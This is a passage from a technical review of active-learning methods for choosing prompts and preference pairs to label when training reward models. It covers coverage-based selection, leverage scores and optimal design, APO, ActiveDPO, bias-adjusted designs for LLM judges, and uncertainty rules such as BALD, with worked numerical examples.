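*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProbCover, which instead fixes a radius and maximizes the share of the pool within that radius of a labelled item. It repeatedly picks the item with the most uncovered neighbours inside the radius, then marks those neighbours as covered. This greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. On the line, with a radius of 0.5, ProbCover picks a medical item first and a Swahili item second. With a radius of 2, labelling one item from either medical group covers both groups, so ProbCover never picks an item from the other.

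Yehuda and colleagues justify the approach with a bound for a simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Purity is the share of points whose neighbours within the radius all have the same label as the point. Coverage of 95% and purity of 95% guarantee an error of at most 10%, but if purity is 60%, the bound rises to 45%. A larger radius raises coverage and lowers purity. ProbCover uses the largest radius at which estimated purity is still 95%, using k-means clusters in place of the unknown labels.

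This heuristic often fails, according to Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*. A fixed radius treats two points as equivalent if the distance between them is just under the radius and as unrelated if it is just over, so small changes can matter a lot. They replaced it with a similarity that fades smoothly with distance, exp(−d²/2σ²), which turns the problem into facility location. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy depended strongly on ProbCover's radius but barely on the width σ. In another example, 80% of the pool's points are in one cluster and 20% are in another. After both methods label the middle of the large cluster, ProbCover picks another point from that cluster, while the smooth version picks one from the small cluster.

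Preference data fit these guarantees poorly. Sener and Savarese also bound the gap between the average loss on all the data and on the labelled data, and their bound tightens as the k-center radius shrinks. They assume that the loss and the labels change gradually with distance and that the trained model makes no errors on its labelled examples. Because annotators often disagree, a reward model could meet the last condition only by memorizing noise. Purity is also hard to define for prompts alone, since two nearly identical prompts can have opposite labels because their responses differ.

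### Why farthest-first selection collects outliers

Greedy k-center picks the prompt least like any already labelled, and nonsense is less like them than almost any real question. Nonsense prompts also tend to be far from each other, so labelling one does little to cover the next. If the example pool contained 50 random strings, greedy k-center could choose all 50 before its first Swahili prompt. That would waste a quarter of a budget of 200 labels, but only 1% of a budget of 5,000.

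Image experiments show the same dependence on budget. When Yehuda and colleagues chose 5 of 600 points, k-center took only outliers. With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, it did worse than ProbCover. With 1,000 labels added to an initial 1,000, only ProbCover clearly beat random selection. With 5,000 added to 5,000, k-center beat random selection and ProbCover was the least effective. The last result agrees with Sener and Savarese, who started from a random labelled set and found that k-center beat every other method they tried, including random selection.

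The quality of the pool also matters. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, used greedy k-center to pick small training sets meant to represent a full dataset. They report that it failed completely on CIFAR-10, whose images come from the web, and attribute the failure to outliers and unrepresentative images. The problem was much smaller on MNIST, a clean and repetitive set of handwritten digits.

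Outliers can be sensible prompts, and they can occur in groups. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on questions about images, with five models and four datasets, and a wide variety of methods failed to beat random selection. The methods tended to select groups of questions that the models couldn't learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing outside facts. Active learning became much more efficient when the pool contained fewer of these questions. But users of a language model may well ask such questions, and its developer may want to know about them, so they might belong in a test even if they are a poor use of training labels.

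Distance to the nearest labeled example remains useful when the groups of interest are rare. Bae and colleagues built versions of their image datasets in which some classes had few examples. K-center generally beat random selection on these versions, but not on the balanced ones. Accuracy with ProbCover sometimes fell as it added labels, probably because the densest regions did not include the rare classes. A pool with 1% Swahili prompts looks more like the unbalanced datasets, so the sensible way to handle outliers is to correct the rule while still favoring distant prompts.

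### Three remedies and their costs

Density weights favour prompts that have close neighbours. One such weight, typicality, is one divided by the average distance to the m nearest neighbours in the pool. TypiClust divides the pool into clusters and labels the most typical item in each. A lone random string has very low typicality, so TypiClust seldom picks it. But small groups of prompts may be sparse too, so density weights can also pass over them. Bae and colleagues found that their smooth coverage rule beat TypiClust by a wider margin on unbalanced data than on balanced data. They suspect that typicality drew TypiClust back to dense areas.

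An outlier allowance lets the rule leave a few items uncovered. Sener and Savarese allowed one item in 10,000. In the example pool that is 10 prompts, too few to exclude 50 random strings. An allowance of 1,000 prompts would exclude the strings, but it would also be almost large enough to leave out the entire Swahili group. Mundt and colleagues propose a related limit for active learning. They estimate each item's probability of being an outlier and choose only items between about 0.5 and 0.95, so that the batch is new to the model but not bizarre.

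Both remedies rely only on distances, which can't distinguish a meaningless prompt from the first Swahili question in the pool. A quality filter can, because it uses the text itself. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, removed examples shorter than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) after noticing that short examples were often low quality and tended to be outliers. They then selected 10,000 examples by various methods and fine-tuned language models on them. With Llama-3-8B, greedy k-center scored 1.31 on a combination of two chat benchmarks, compared with 1.20 for random selection. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the scores were 1.45 and 0.87.

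Every method used the filtered data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. It does show that farthest-first selection can work on text once the worst outliers are removed. The filter's 256-token minimum would exclude most ordinary questions if it were applied to prompts alone. A better filter would be a language model that can read Swahili and judge whether a prompt makes sense.

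### How well the measures track diversity

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on datasets whose diversity they controlled. They separated three properties: the number of categories (variety), how evenly items are spread over them (balance) and how different the categories are from each other (disparity). For each property, they built sequences of five 10,000-item datasets in which only that property increased. They used a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to check whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order.

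Six measures achieved a correlation of at least 0.9 on all three properties with little variation between repetitions on simulated vectors, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to all the others are distributed, had the highest average on the Wikipedia sentences, at 0.88. The averages were 0.85 for cluster inertia (the total squared distance of items from their cluster centres), 0.82 for the mean distance to the nearest neighbour and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Some of the drop may come from the text, since about 18% of the sentences in a manual check didn't match their assigned topic.

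The mean distance between all pairs did much worse, and its correlation on Wikipedia text was about half as high as on simulated data. Jin and colleagues used this measure to compare crowdworkers' prompts with real users' prompts. Su and colleagues advise against it and recommend graph entropy for general use, or the Vendi score as an alternative that takes less computation. However, the ranking of the measures depends on the embedding. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with one embedding model and 0.50 with another.

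The benchmark covers only measures that describe a dataset on its own, so it doesn't test the k-center radius or facility location. It also treats a more even dataset as more diverse, which may not be what a developer wants. If regions are weighted by usage, the ideal labelled set would match the example pool's 70/25/4/1 split, but every measure that responds correctly to balance would rank that set below an equal split.

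### Coverage and model quality

Developers care about diversity mainly because they hope it leads to better models. Yang and colleagues tested this link with 53 instruction datasets of 10,000 examples each. They used several selection methods and random draws to build the datasets, and made some deliberately repetitive. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each dataset and correlated its performance with 11 existing diversity measures. They then repeated the experiment with 25 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the average of two correlation coefficients for some of the measures.

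| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Facility location is the clearest example of a measure that can mislead. In the Qwen experiment, the k-center dataset scored lower on it than a random sample from Dolly, a dataset written by a company's employees. Yet the model trained on the k-center data performed best of all those compared, and the one trained on Dolly performed worst. Facility location gives higher scores to datasets that represent dense regions well, while k-center by design selects many of its examples from other regions.

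NovelSum, Yang and colleagues' own measure, adds up each example's distances to the others. It gives more weight to near neighbours and stretches distances in dense regions, where a model may still learn different things from examples that look alike. Selecting data to maximize NovelSum raised Llama's score on MT-bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 6.18 with random selection to 6.47. However, Yang and colleagues designed the measure after studying where older ones failed on the Llama datasets. It is also sensitive to its settings, and a stronger density adjustment lowered the correlation to 0.76. The 0.90 on Qwen is therefore better evidence than the 0.97 on Llama.

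Even that figure partly reflects an easy task, because some of the datasets contained only 100 distinct examples repeated many times. A measure can achieve a high correlation just by separating those datasets from the rest. Differences between sensible selection methods were much smaller. The experiments concern instruction tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, so the results may not carry over to preference data. Su and colleagues also point out that a measure may correlate with performance because it reflects something other than diversity.

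The coverage of a labelled set is even weaker evidence about the model trained on it. Adding one English medical prompt and one Swahili prompt to the example's 100 labels would raise the share of groups with a label from 50% to 100%. But the reward model would have trained on only one Swahili comparison, perhaps between two equally poor answers, so its error rate on Swahili prompts could easily stay the same. Low coverage doesn't prove that a model is weak either, since it may have learned enough about medicine and Swahili before anyone collected preferences.

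A developer can check whether errors rise with distance from the training labels by labelling a random set of test prompts, sorting them by distance to the nearest training label, and comparing error rates. If the distant prompts have no more errors than the near ones, distance in the chosen representation is a poor guide to where new labels would help.

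## Leverage scores and optimal design

A prompt's distance from the nearest labelled prompt can overstate how useful its label would be. Suppose a developer has labelled many requests for code and many questions in Swahili, but no requests for code in Swahili. Such a request may lie far from every labelled prompt, yet a linear model can predict its label well by adding the estimated effects of the two features. Leverage scores account for this. They come from ordinary linear regression and apply to preference pairs with two changes.

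### From the hat matrix to a score for new prompts

Suppose each labelled prompt has a feature vector x and a numerical label, such as a rating. Let X be the matrix whose rows are these vectors, X' its transpose and y the list of labels. Least squares chooses the weights w = (X'X)⁻¹X'y, so the fitted values are

ŷ = Xw = Hy, where H = X(X'X)⁻¹X'

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because multiplying y by H gives the fitted values, ŷ. The leverage of a labelled prompt is its entry on the diagonal of H, which equals x'(X'X)⁻¹x. If the prompt's label rose by one, its fitted value would rise by this amount. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of features (provided none is redundant), so with 100 labels and four features they average 0.04. A leverage near 1 means the other labels contain almost no information about that prompt. Leverage depends on the features but not the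 labels, unlike Cook's distance, which a later section covers.

A candidate that nobody has labelled gets a similar score:

h(x) = x'(X'X + kI)⁻¹x

Here I is the identity matrix and k is the ridge term. Without k, the inverse would not exist if some feature had never appeared in the labelled data. The score can exceed 1 when x has a large norm or k is small.

A high leverage score also means that the linear model's prediction for that prompt is still uncertain. If the label noise has variance s², the prediction at x has variance s²·h(x). With a ridge term, this is the posterior variance if each weight has a prior with mean zero and variance s²/k.

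Labelling that prompt also reduces the uncertainty about the weights as a whole. Write A for X'X + kI. The larger the determinant of A, the smaller the region of weights that fit the data. Adding a row x changes A to A + xx', and a standard identity gives

det(A + xx') = det(A)·(1 + h(x))

Adding a candidate with leverage score h therefore raises the log-determinant by ln(1 + h). A score of 1 doubles the determinant, and a score of 0.01 raises it by 1%.

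### The four-group example

Suppose k is 1 and each of the four groups in the example pool has its own feature, which equals 1 for prompts in the group and 0 for all others. With 80 coding labels and 20 writing labels, A is a diagonal matrix with entries 81, 21, 1 and 1.

| Group | Labels so far | Score | Rise in log-determinant | Score after one English medical label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 1/81 | 0.012 | 1/81 |
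| Writing | 20 | 1/21 | 0.047 | 1/21 |
| Medical | 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1/2 |
| Medical, in Swahili | 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 |

The Swahili score stays at 1 after the English medical label because the two groups have no features in common. This is unrealistic, since a question about fever has much the same content in both languages. Suppose instead that a Swahili prompt shares half its squared feature length with English medical prompts, so its vector is (0, 0, √0.5, √0.5). Its score is 1 before any labels are collected and 0.5/2 + 0.5/1 = 0.75 after one English medical label. More English medical labels can bring the score close to 0.5 but no lower, because they give no information about the Swahili half.

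The result depends heavily on the representation. If an embedding barely encoded language, so that the two groups shared 95% of the squared length, 100 English medical labels would cut the Swahili score to about 0.06. The developer would then have little reason to label any Swahili prompts, even if annotators judge Swahili answers differently. Leverage can also overrate a useless prompt, since a string of random characters with its own feature would score 1, the same as the first Swahili prompt. It therefore needs the same protection against outliers as k-center.

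The ridge term k controls how strongly the scores favour unmeasured directions. With k = 1, a medical prompt scores 81 times as high as a coding prompt. With k = 10, the scores are 1/10 and 1/90, so the medical prompt scores only 9 times as high. The choice of k matters more when features outnumber labels, a case that a later section discusses.

### Choosing a whole batch

Optimal design, a branch of statistics, is used to choose the whole batch at once. Each criterion scores a batch by computing a single number from M, the information matrix that the developer would have after labelling the batch, and the best batch is the one with the best score. The table shows the best batch of 200 for the example pool, with independent features and k = 1.

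| Criterion | What it optimizes | Plain reading | Coding / writing / medical / Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Largest det(M) | Smallest region of plausible weights | 0 / 53 / 73 / 74 |
| A-optimal | Smallest trace of M⁻¹ | Smallest total variance of the weights | 0 / 53 / 73 / 74 |
| G-optimal | Smallest maximum of x'M⁻¹x | Smallest uncertainty on the worst-measured prompt | 0 / 53 / 73 / 74 |
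| Average over the target | Smallest Σ t(g)·x'M⁻¹x | Smallest uncertainty on a typical prompt from the target | 74 / 72 / 36 / 18 |

D-, A- and G-optimal design give the same allocation here because the four features are independent and equally long. All three even out the label counts, and coding already has more than an equal share. Otherwise, the allocations can differ. For example, if the Swahili feature were half as long as the English medical one, A-optimal design would give Swahili about twice as many labels as English medical, while D- and G-optimal design would still give them equal numbers.

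None of the three uses the target distribution, so they would give Swahili prompts the same weight whether they made up 1% or 0.01% of usage. The version in the last row averages the uncertainty over the target distribution, here with usage weights. Ideal label counts are then roughly proportional to the square root of each group's share, so Swahili prompts get 18 labels, compared with two in a random draw and 74 under D-optimal design. A developer who has written down a target distribution has good reason to prefer this version.

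As with k-center, finding the exact best batch is rarely feasible, so the usual substitute is greedy selection:

1. Score every candidate and pick the highest.
2. Add its xx' to the matrix, as if it already had a label.
3. Recompute the scores and repeat until the batch is full.

*Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) describes such one-step-ahead procedures as an established way to approximate D-optimal designs. Each pick can only lower the scores of the remaining candidates, so the gains from successive picks diminish. A general theorem about functions with diminishing gains guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible rise in the log-determinant. In linear regression, the update in step 2 needs no label, so the developer can choose all 200 prompts before annotation starts.

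Skipping the update saves computing time but changes which prompts are selected. If the developer scored the example pool once and took the top 200, all 5,000 medical prompts would tie with a score of 1. Breaking the ties at random would give about 160 English medical prompts, 40 Swahili ones and no writing prompts. In a real pool, the top 200 might be near-copies of one another.

### What changes with preference pairs

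For preference pairs, the feature difference d replaces x, and each pair has weight p(1 − p), where p is the predicted win probability. A candidate pair's score is then p(1 − p)·d'M⁻¹d, where M is the information matrix from past pairs plus kI.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win, 0.048 when one has a 95% chance of winning and 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. But a pair may be at 50% because its responses barely differ, in which case d is close to zero and the label provides almost no information. For a single feature with weight w, the information is d²·p(1 − p), which peaks when the gap in reward is about 2.4 and the better response wins about 92% of the time. Choosing only the pairs closest to 50% can therefore miss the most informative ones.

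To calculate the score, the developer has to estimate p with the current reward model. If the model wrongly gives one response a 99% chance of winning, the pair's score is only 4% of what it would be at 50%, so the rule tends to skip the pair that would reveal the error.

The other change matters more for choosing prompts. Features that describe only the prompt drop out of d, and all four features in the example describe only the prompt. Every comparison between two responses to the same prompt therefore has d = 0 and a score of zero, whether the prompt is about coding or is the first Swahili question in the dataset.

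A pair's leverage score depends on whether the representation lets annotators' standards differ between groups. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ in accuracy. If the model has a separate accuracy feature for each group, a Swahili pair points in an unmeasured direction and has a far higher leverage score than a coding pair. With a single accuracy feature for all groups, the Swahili pair adds no more information than another coding pair would. Real representations probably fall between these extremes, because language models' features mix the prompt with the response.

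Before generating responses, a developer can therefore compute leverage on prompt embeddings to find topics and languages the data lack. Once each prompt has two responses, the developer can compute leverage on the differences between their features to find the comparisons that would be most informative for training the reward model. A prompt can score high on the first measure and low on the second if the model gives it two nearly identical answers. In that case, generating more varied answers might help more than finding another prompt.

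### Comparisons across prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts avoids the cancellation and links scores across prompts, which ordinary pairs can't do. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that a dataset comparing only poems with poems and code with code gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

An arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't matter when the scores are used to choose among answers to that prompt, but it matters when scores from different prompts are compared. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to keep the top 30% of responses from a pool that covered 378 prompts. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking of responses to every prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the responses kept fell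 by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original scores evidently contained some real information about differences between prompts, even though training on ordinary pairs doesn't ensure this. A developer who looks for weak spots by finding prompts with low average reward depends on that information, and a low average for Swahili could simply be an arbitrary offset.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for comparing responses to different prompts. Such responses tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt, so annotators should pick the better one more reliably. However, a very lopsided comparison has a small p(1 − p), so it provides little information under the information formula. It is also unclear how an annotator should compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a good poem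 and a mediocre Python function.

### The case against uniform sampling

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use leverage to argue that drawing prompts uniformly at random can fail badly. They construct a pool of N prompts with two responses each. For all but one prompt, the better response's features minus the worse one's are (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α·(1/2, √3/2), so the better response scores α/2 higher for every prompt.

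A developer who samples far fewer than N prompts will probably miss the odd one. If the sample misses it and every annotator picks the better response, the best-fitting weights of the permitted length are (α, 0). These weights give the right answer on all the ordinary prompts, but on the odd prompt they score the worse response α/2 higher. The developer loses α/2 on that prompt, and more labels don't help until the sample includes it.

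Das and colleagues set α to 2·ln(N − 1), where N is the number of prompts, which makes annotators almost perfectly reliable. The failure then has a probability of at least 1 − 2T/N, where T is the number of labels. With 100,000 prompts and 200 labels, the probability is at least 99.6%, and the loss on the odd prompt is about 11.5 points of reward.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions are narrow. It measures the loss on the worst prompt in the pool, so it doesn't show that random sampling is poor on average. Averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the loss is about 0.0001 points. The odd prompt is also 1,000 times rarer than the Swahili group in the example pool. A random draw of 1,000 prompts would almost always include at least one from that group. The proof also assumes that T is much smaller than N, since otherwise the developer could label everything. It supports active selection when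 rare prompts matter far out of proportion to their frequency, as some medical or safety prompts do.

Their alternative, Active Preference Optimization (APO), picks the prompt and pair with the highest leverage. In the constructed pool, with k = 1 and the p(1 − p) weights left out, labeling one ordinary prompt lowers the score of the other ordinary prompts to 0.5. The odd prompt still scores 0.875, so APO would label it next.

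Das and colleagues also prove that APO's worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound includes a factor of √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). In the constructed pool, κ is at least 100,000, so the bound is too loose to be informative with 200 labels. So the two theorems together don't prove that APO beats random sampling on that pool, although the direct calculation suggests it would.

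Das and colleagues tested a simpler version that ignores p(1 − p), scores all the pairs once per batch and takes the top ones without updating the matrix in between. On film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences, a reward model trained on 5% of the data, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the final model won 60% of comparisons against one trained on randomly chosen pairs. To show the value of careful selection, they had filled the training pool for this second test with hard cases. Of its 8,000 pairs, 4,500 were close to ties and only 1,000 had a clear winner. Careful selection might help less with a pool of ordinary prompts.

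### Testing design rules on reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton's *Reviving The Classics*, which appeared at ICML 2025 as *Active Reward Modeling*, makes a broader comparison. They tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using embeddings from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B). The reward model was a small neural network on top of fixed embeddings. They used its last hidden layer as the feature vector φ and recomputed φ after each round of training.

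Shen, Sun and Ton tested two D-optimal rules for choosing which pairs to label. One used only the information in the new batch, while the other also counted the information from past labels. They compared these with other rules, including choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gap, a D-optimal rule that left out p(1 − p), and BatchBALD, which is based on model uncertainty. They measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

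Both D-optimal rules outperformed the others and gave steadier results over five repetitions. They improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Allowing comparisons across prompts generally improved all the rules, with the largest gain for the one that picks pairs near 50%.

This result may not carry over to prompt selection, for three reasons. A larger reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't test how well the rules work when annotators disagree. It also doesn't test whether people can compare answers to unrelated prompts, because a reward model can score any answer. Finally, the rules chose pairs only from a random draw of 500 prompts in each round. A draw of that size from the example pool would include about five Swahili prompts.

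Shen, Sun and Ton also replaced greedy selection with a faster approximation. They start with every candidate in the batch, calculate how much the determinant would fall if each one counted slightly less, and keep the candidates with the largest falls. This amounts to ranking each pair by its leverage within the whole candidate set. The method could choose badly from a pool with small, uniform groups. In the four-group example with independent features, each Swahili prompt would have a leverage of about 1/1,000, the highest in the pool, so all 200 picks would be in Swahili. Shen, Sun and Ton mention sampling in proportion to leverage as an alternative, which would give each group about 50 labels because a group's leverages add up to about 1 whatever its size.

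### Using the language model's own gradients

APO and *Reviving The Classics* both assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and uses the language model being trained. It computes the gradient of DPO's implied reward for each of the two responses, takes the difference as d, and calculates the leverage score from d without the p(1 − p) factor. Prompt-only terms still cancel, but the gradients depend on the prompt because the same weights affect different prompts differently.

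A full gradient has billions of entries, so Lin and colleagues calculate it only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. Smaller projections worked less well, and larger ones worked no better. Lin and colleagues also scale each gradient to the same norm, because otherwise the length of a response would influence its score. Unlike APO's practical version, ActiveDPO updates the matrix after every pick within a batch.

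In each round, Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 random prompts, generated three responses to each, and selected 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. They tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarization and long-form question answering. ActiveDPO generally led to responses with higher average reward than random selection, APO or the method of Muldrew and colleagues, although the methods ended with similar rewards in one test. APO's results varied between settings. APO was limited to its original responses, while ActiveDPO used responses from the latest model, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. The labels and the evaluation scores came from the same reward model.

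Another of their experiments supports tailoring the choice of prompts to the model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the best result for one version produced the worst for the other. Prompts chosen to address one model's weaknesses may therefore be a poor choice for its successor.

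### Uncertainty that matters for decisions

A wide margin of error doesn't always justify another label. Suppose one response leads the other by an estimated 3 ± 2 points in one pair and 0.3 ± 0.5 points in a second pair. Selecting by leverage would pick the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval, from 1 to 5, is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second interval, from −0.2 to 0.8, includes zero, so a few more labels could settle which response is better.

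*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) builds a selection rule on this observation. The rule subtracts the size of the estimated lead from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. For the two pairs above, the results are −1 and 0.2, so it picks the second. The paper illustrates the benefit with d independent features, where one weight is a small number ε and the rest are 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on leverage needs about d/ε² labels to identify every winner, while the new rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

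Zhao and Jun prove a problem-dependent guarantee for a second, more elaborate algorithm. The number of labels it needs depends on the ratio of each pair's variance to its squared lead, so the guarantee is better when few pairs are close. Earlier guarantees, including APO's, cover only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also show that the main term of their guarantee is close to the best possible if no true lead is too large.

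The theory assumes that every pair has a true winner, so the rule could keep requesting labels for pairs on which annotators are evenly split. A developer could exclude pairs that remain close after several labels, but would have to choose the cut-off. The theory also treats all pairs as equally important to get right.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's human preference labels, using fixed Gemma 2 embeddings and batches of 50. It produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random selection, APO and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early on but then stalled, while choosing the closest comparisons started slowly and caught up. This makes sense because the model's early estimates are too poor to identify close comparisons, and later most directions are already well measured. The simpler rule's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller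 when the reward models picked the best of eight new responses.

Errors in the reward matter only if they change what the language model does. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) derive a criterion for DPO that minimizes a trace, as A-optimal design does, but gives more weight to the directions that affect the trained model's quality. They prove that this trace governs how well DPO, or any other method, can do with a given set of comparisons. Their procedure generates many responses to each prompt, then allocates labels across the possible pairs from all prompts together, so some prompts may get several labels and others none. It needs no earlier labels, so it suits a developer who sends annotators one large batch.

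### Designs for biased judges

Many developers now use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. These judges have biases, such as favoring longer answers, and carefully selecting which comparisons they judge can make the problem worse. A judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary comparisons but not over the unusual ones that a selection rule tends to pick.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, include the bias in the model. They assume that the judge's log-odds of preferring a response are X'θ + W'a, where X'θ is the difference in human reward and W'a is the judge's bias. Labels must now serve to estimate both θ and a. If A is the information about θ, D the information about a and C the overlap between them, the useful information about human preferences is

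A − C·D⁻¹·C'

Suppose the judge, who may favour length as well as accuracy, compares 100 pairs in which one response is more accurate. Each label contributes 0.25, so A and D are both 25. If the accurate response is always longer, C is also 25 and the useful information is zero, because the labels can't separate a preference for accuracy from one for length. If the accurate response is longer in 75 pairs and shorter in 25, C is 12.5 and the useful information is 18.75. With an even split, C is zero and the useful information is 25. An ordinary leverage score for accuracy would be the same for all three sets.

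Du, Zhang and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), picks the comparisons that leave the least uncertainty after this adjustment, with uncertainty weighted by its effect on the model's behaviour. They tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They used 17 judges and added 32–512 human labels to 256–1,024 judge labels. In the table, regret measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned reward is from that implied by a reference reward fitted to other human votes.

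| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Predictions closest to 50% | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| D-optimal, counting past labels | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| Weighted by behaviour, no bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection halved the regret of random selection, and NAOD reduced it further. Choosing the closest comparisons was much worse than choosing at random. But the learned reward agreed with human choices about equally often under every rule, with NAOD only 0.05 percentage points ahead of random selection. The reward and the bias each had just two features in this test, which limited how much any rule could improve predictions. A developer would want a larger effect on human judgements before accepting the extra complexity.

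NAOD also needs a good description of the judge's bias, which the developer has to learn from earlier comparisons labelled by both people and the judge. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, NAOD did worse than the version without the bias adjustment when there were few earlier comparisons. The two did about equally well when there were as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, and NAOD did better when there were twice as many.

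## Using the model's own uncertainty

Leverage scores depend mostly on which features the labelled pairs already cover. Uncertainty rules instead pick comparisons whose outcome the current model can't predict. Those labels should change the model most, but only if more labels can remove the uncertainty. Preference data also contain a lot of uncertainty that more labels can't remove.

### Entropy, margin, disagreement and BALD

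Let p be the predicted probability that response *a* beats response *b*. The simplest rule scores a pair by the entropy of its label:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 90% and zero when the outcome is certain. Margin sampling uses the gap in reward, |r(x, a) − r(x, b)|, and picks the smallest. In the Bradley-Terry model a small gap means a prediction near 50%, so with a single reward model the two rules rank pairs identically. (A later section covers how margin sampling behaves with thousands of features.)

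A single prediction of 50% can't show whether the model lacks data or the responses are evenly matched. An ensemble can help. The developer trains K reward models in slightly different ways and compares their predictions p₁ to p_K, whose average is p̄. Ensemble disagreement is the variance of these predictions, (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)². Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a related score, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD):

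BALD = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(p_k)

Here h(p̄) is the total uncertainty about the label, and the average of h(p_k) is the part that would remain if the developer knew which member was right. BALD is high when the members are each confident but disagree with each other. The table shows four invented prompts and an ensemble of two.

| Prompt | Members' predictions | Average | Entropy (bits) | Variance | BALD (bits) |
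|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever question in Swahili | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Poem in one of two styles | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Python function | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Business email | 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The Swahili question and the poem have the same entropy, but only a label for the Swahili question would teach the model anything. Suppose the two members start with equal weight and an annotator picks response *a* for the Swahili question. Bayes' rule raises the weight of the member that predicted 0.9 from 50% to 90%, and the ensemble's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A label for the poem would change neither the weights nor the prediction, because both members made the same prediction.

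The Swahili label also reduces the uncertainty about which member is right from 1 bit to 0.47, and this reduction of 0.53 bits is exactly the BALD score. Houlsby and colleagues show that the two are always equal. This is useful because uncertainty over a large model's weights is usually intractable to measure, whereas BALD needs only predicted labels. (In the linear reward model, trying to learn as much as possible about the weights leads to D-optimal design.) The Python function and the email have the same variance, but BALD scores the email higher because its label is likely to be less noisy.

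Muldrew and colleagues use entropy and margin differently. They estimate the entropy of the language model's responses to a prompt from eight samples, as −(1/N) Σ log π(yₙ | x). This needs no reward model, but it reflects how many ways there are to answer, not how well the model answers. "Write a poem about autumn" scores high regardless of how good the poems are. Long answers also raise the score because the formula sums over every token. For the margin, they keep the pairs with the largest gap, the reverse of margin sampling, because DPO makes its biggest corrections where the model is confidently wrong.

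Their results favour pairs with large gaps. With GPT-4 as both annotator and judge, and nine runs per rule, the film-review model trained on these pairs won 82% of comparisons after 256 labels, compared with 76% for random choice. The lead shrank to two percentage points after 768 labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates after 512 labels were 60% for large-gap pairs and 56% for random choice. Choosing by entropy alone did little better than random choice on either task. A later section covers Oh and colleagues' test of a similar combination with newer models.

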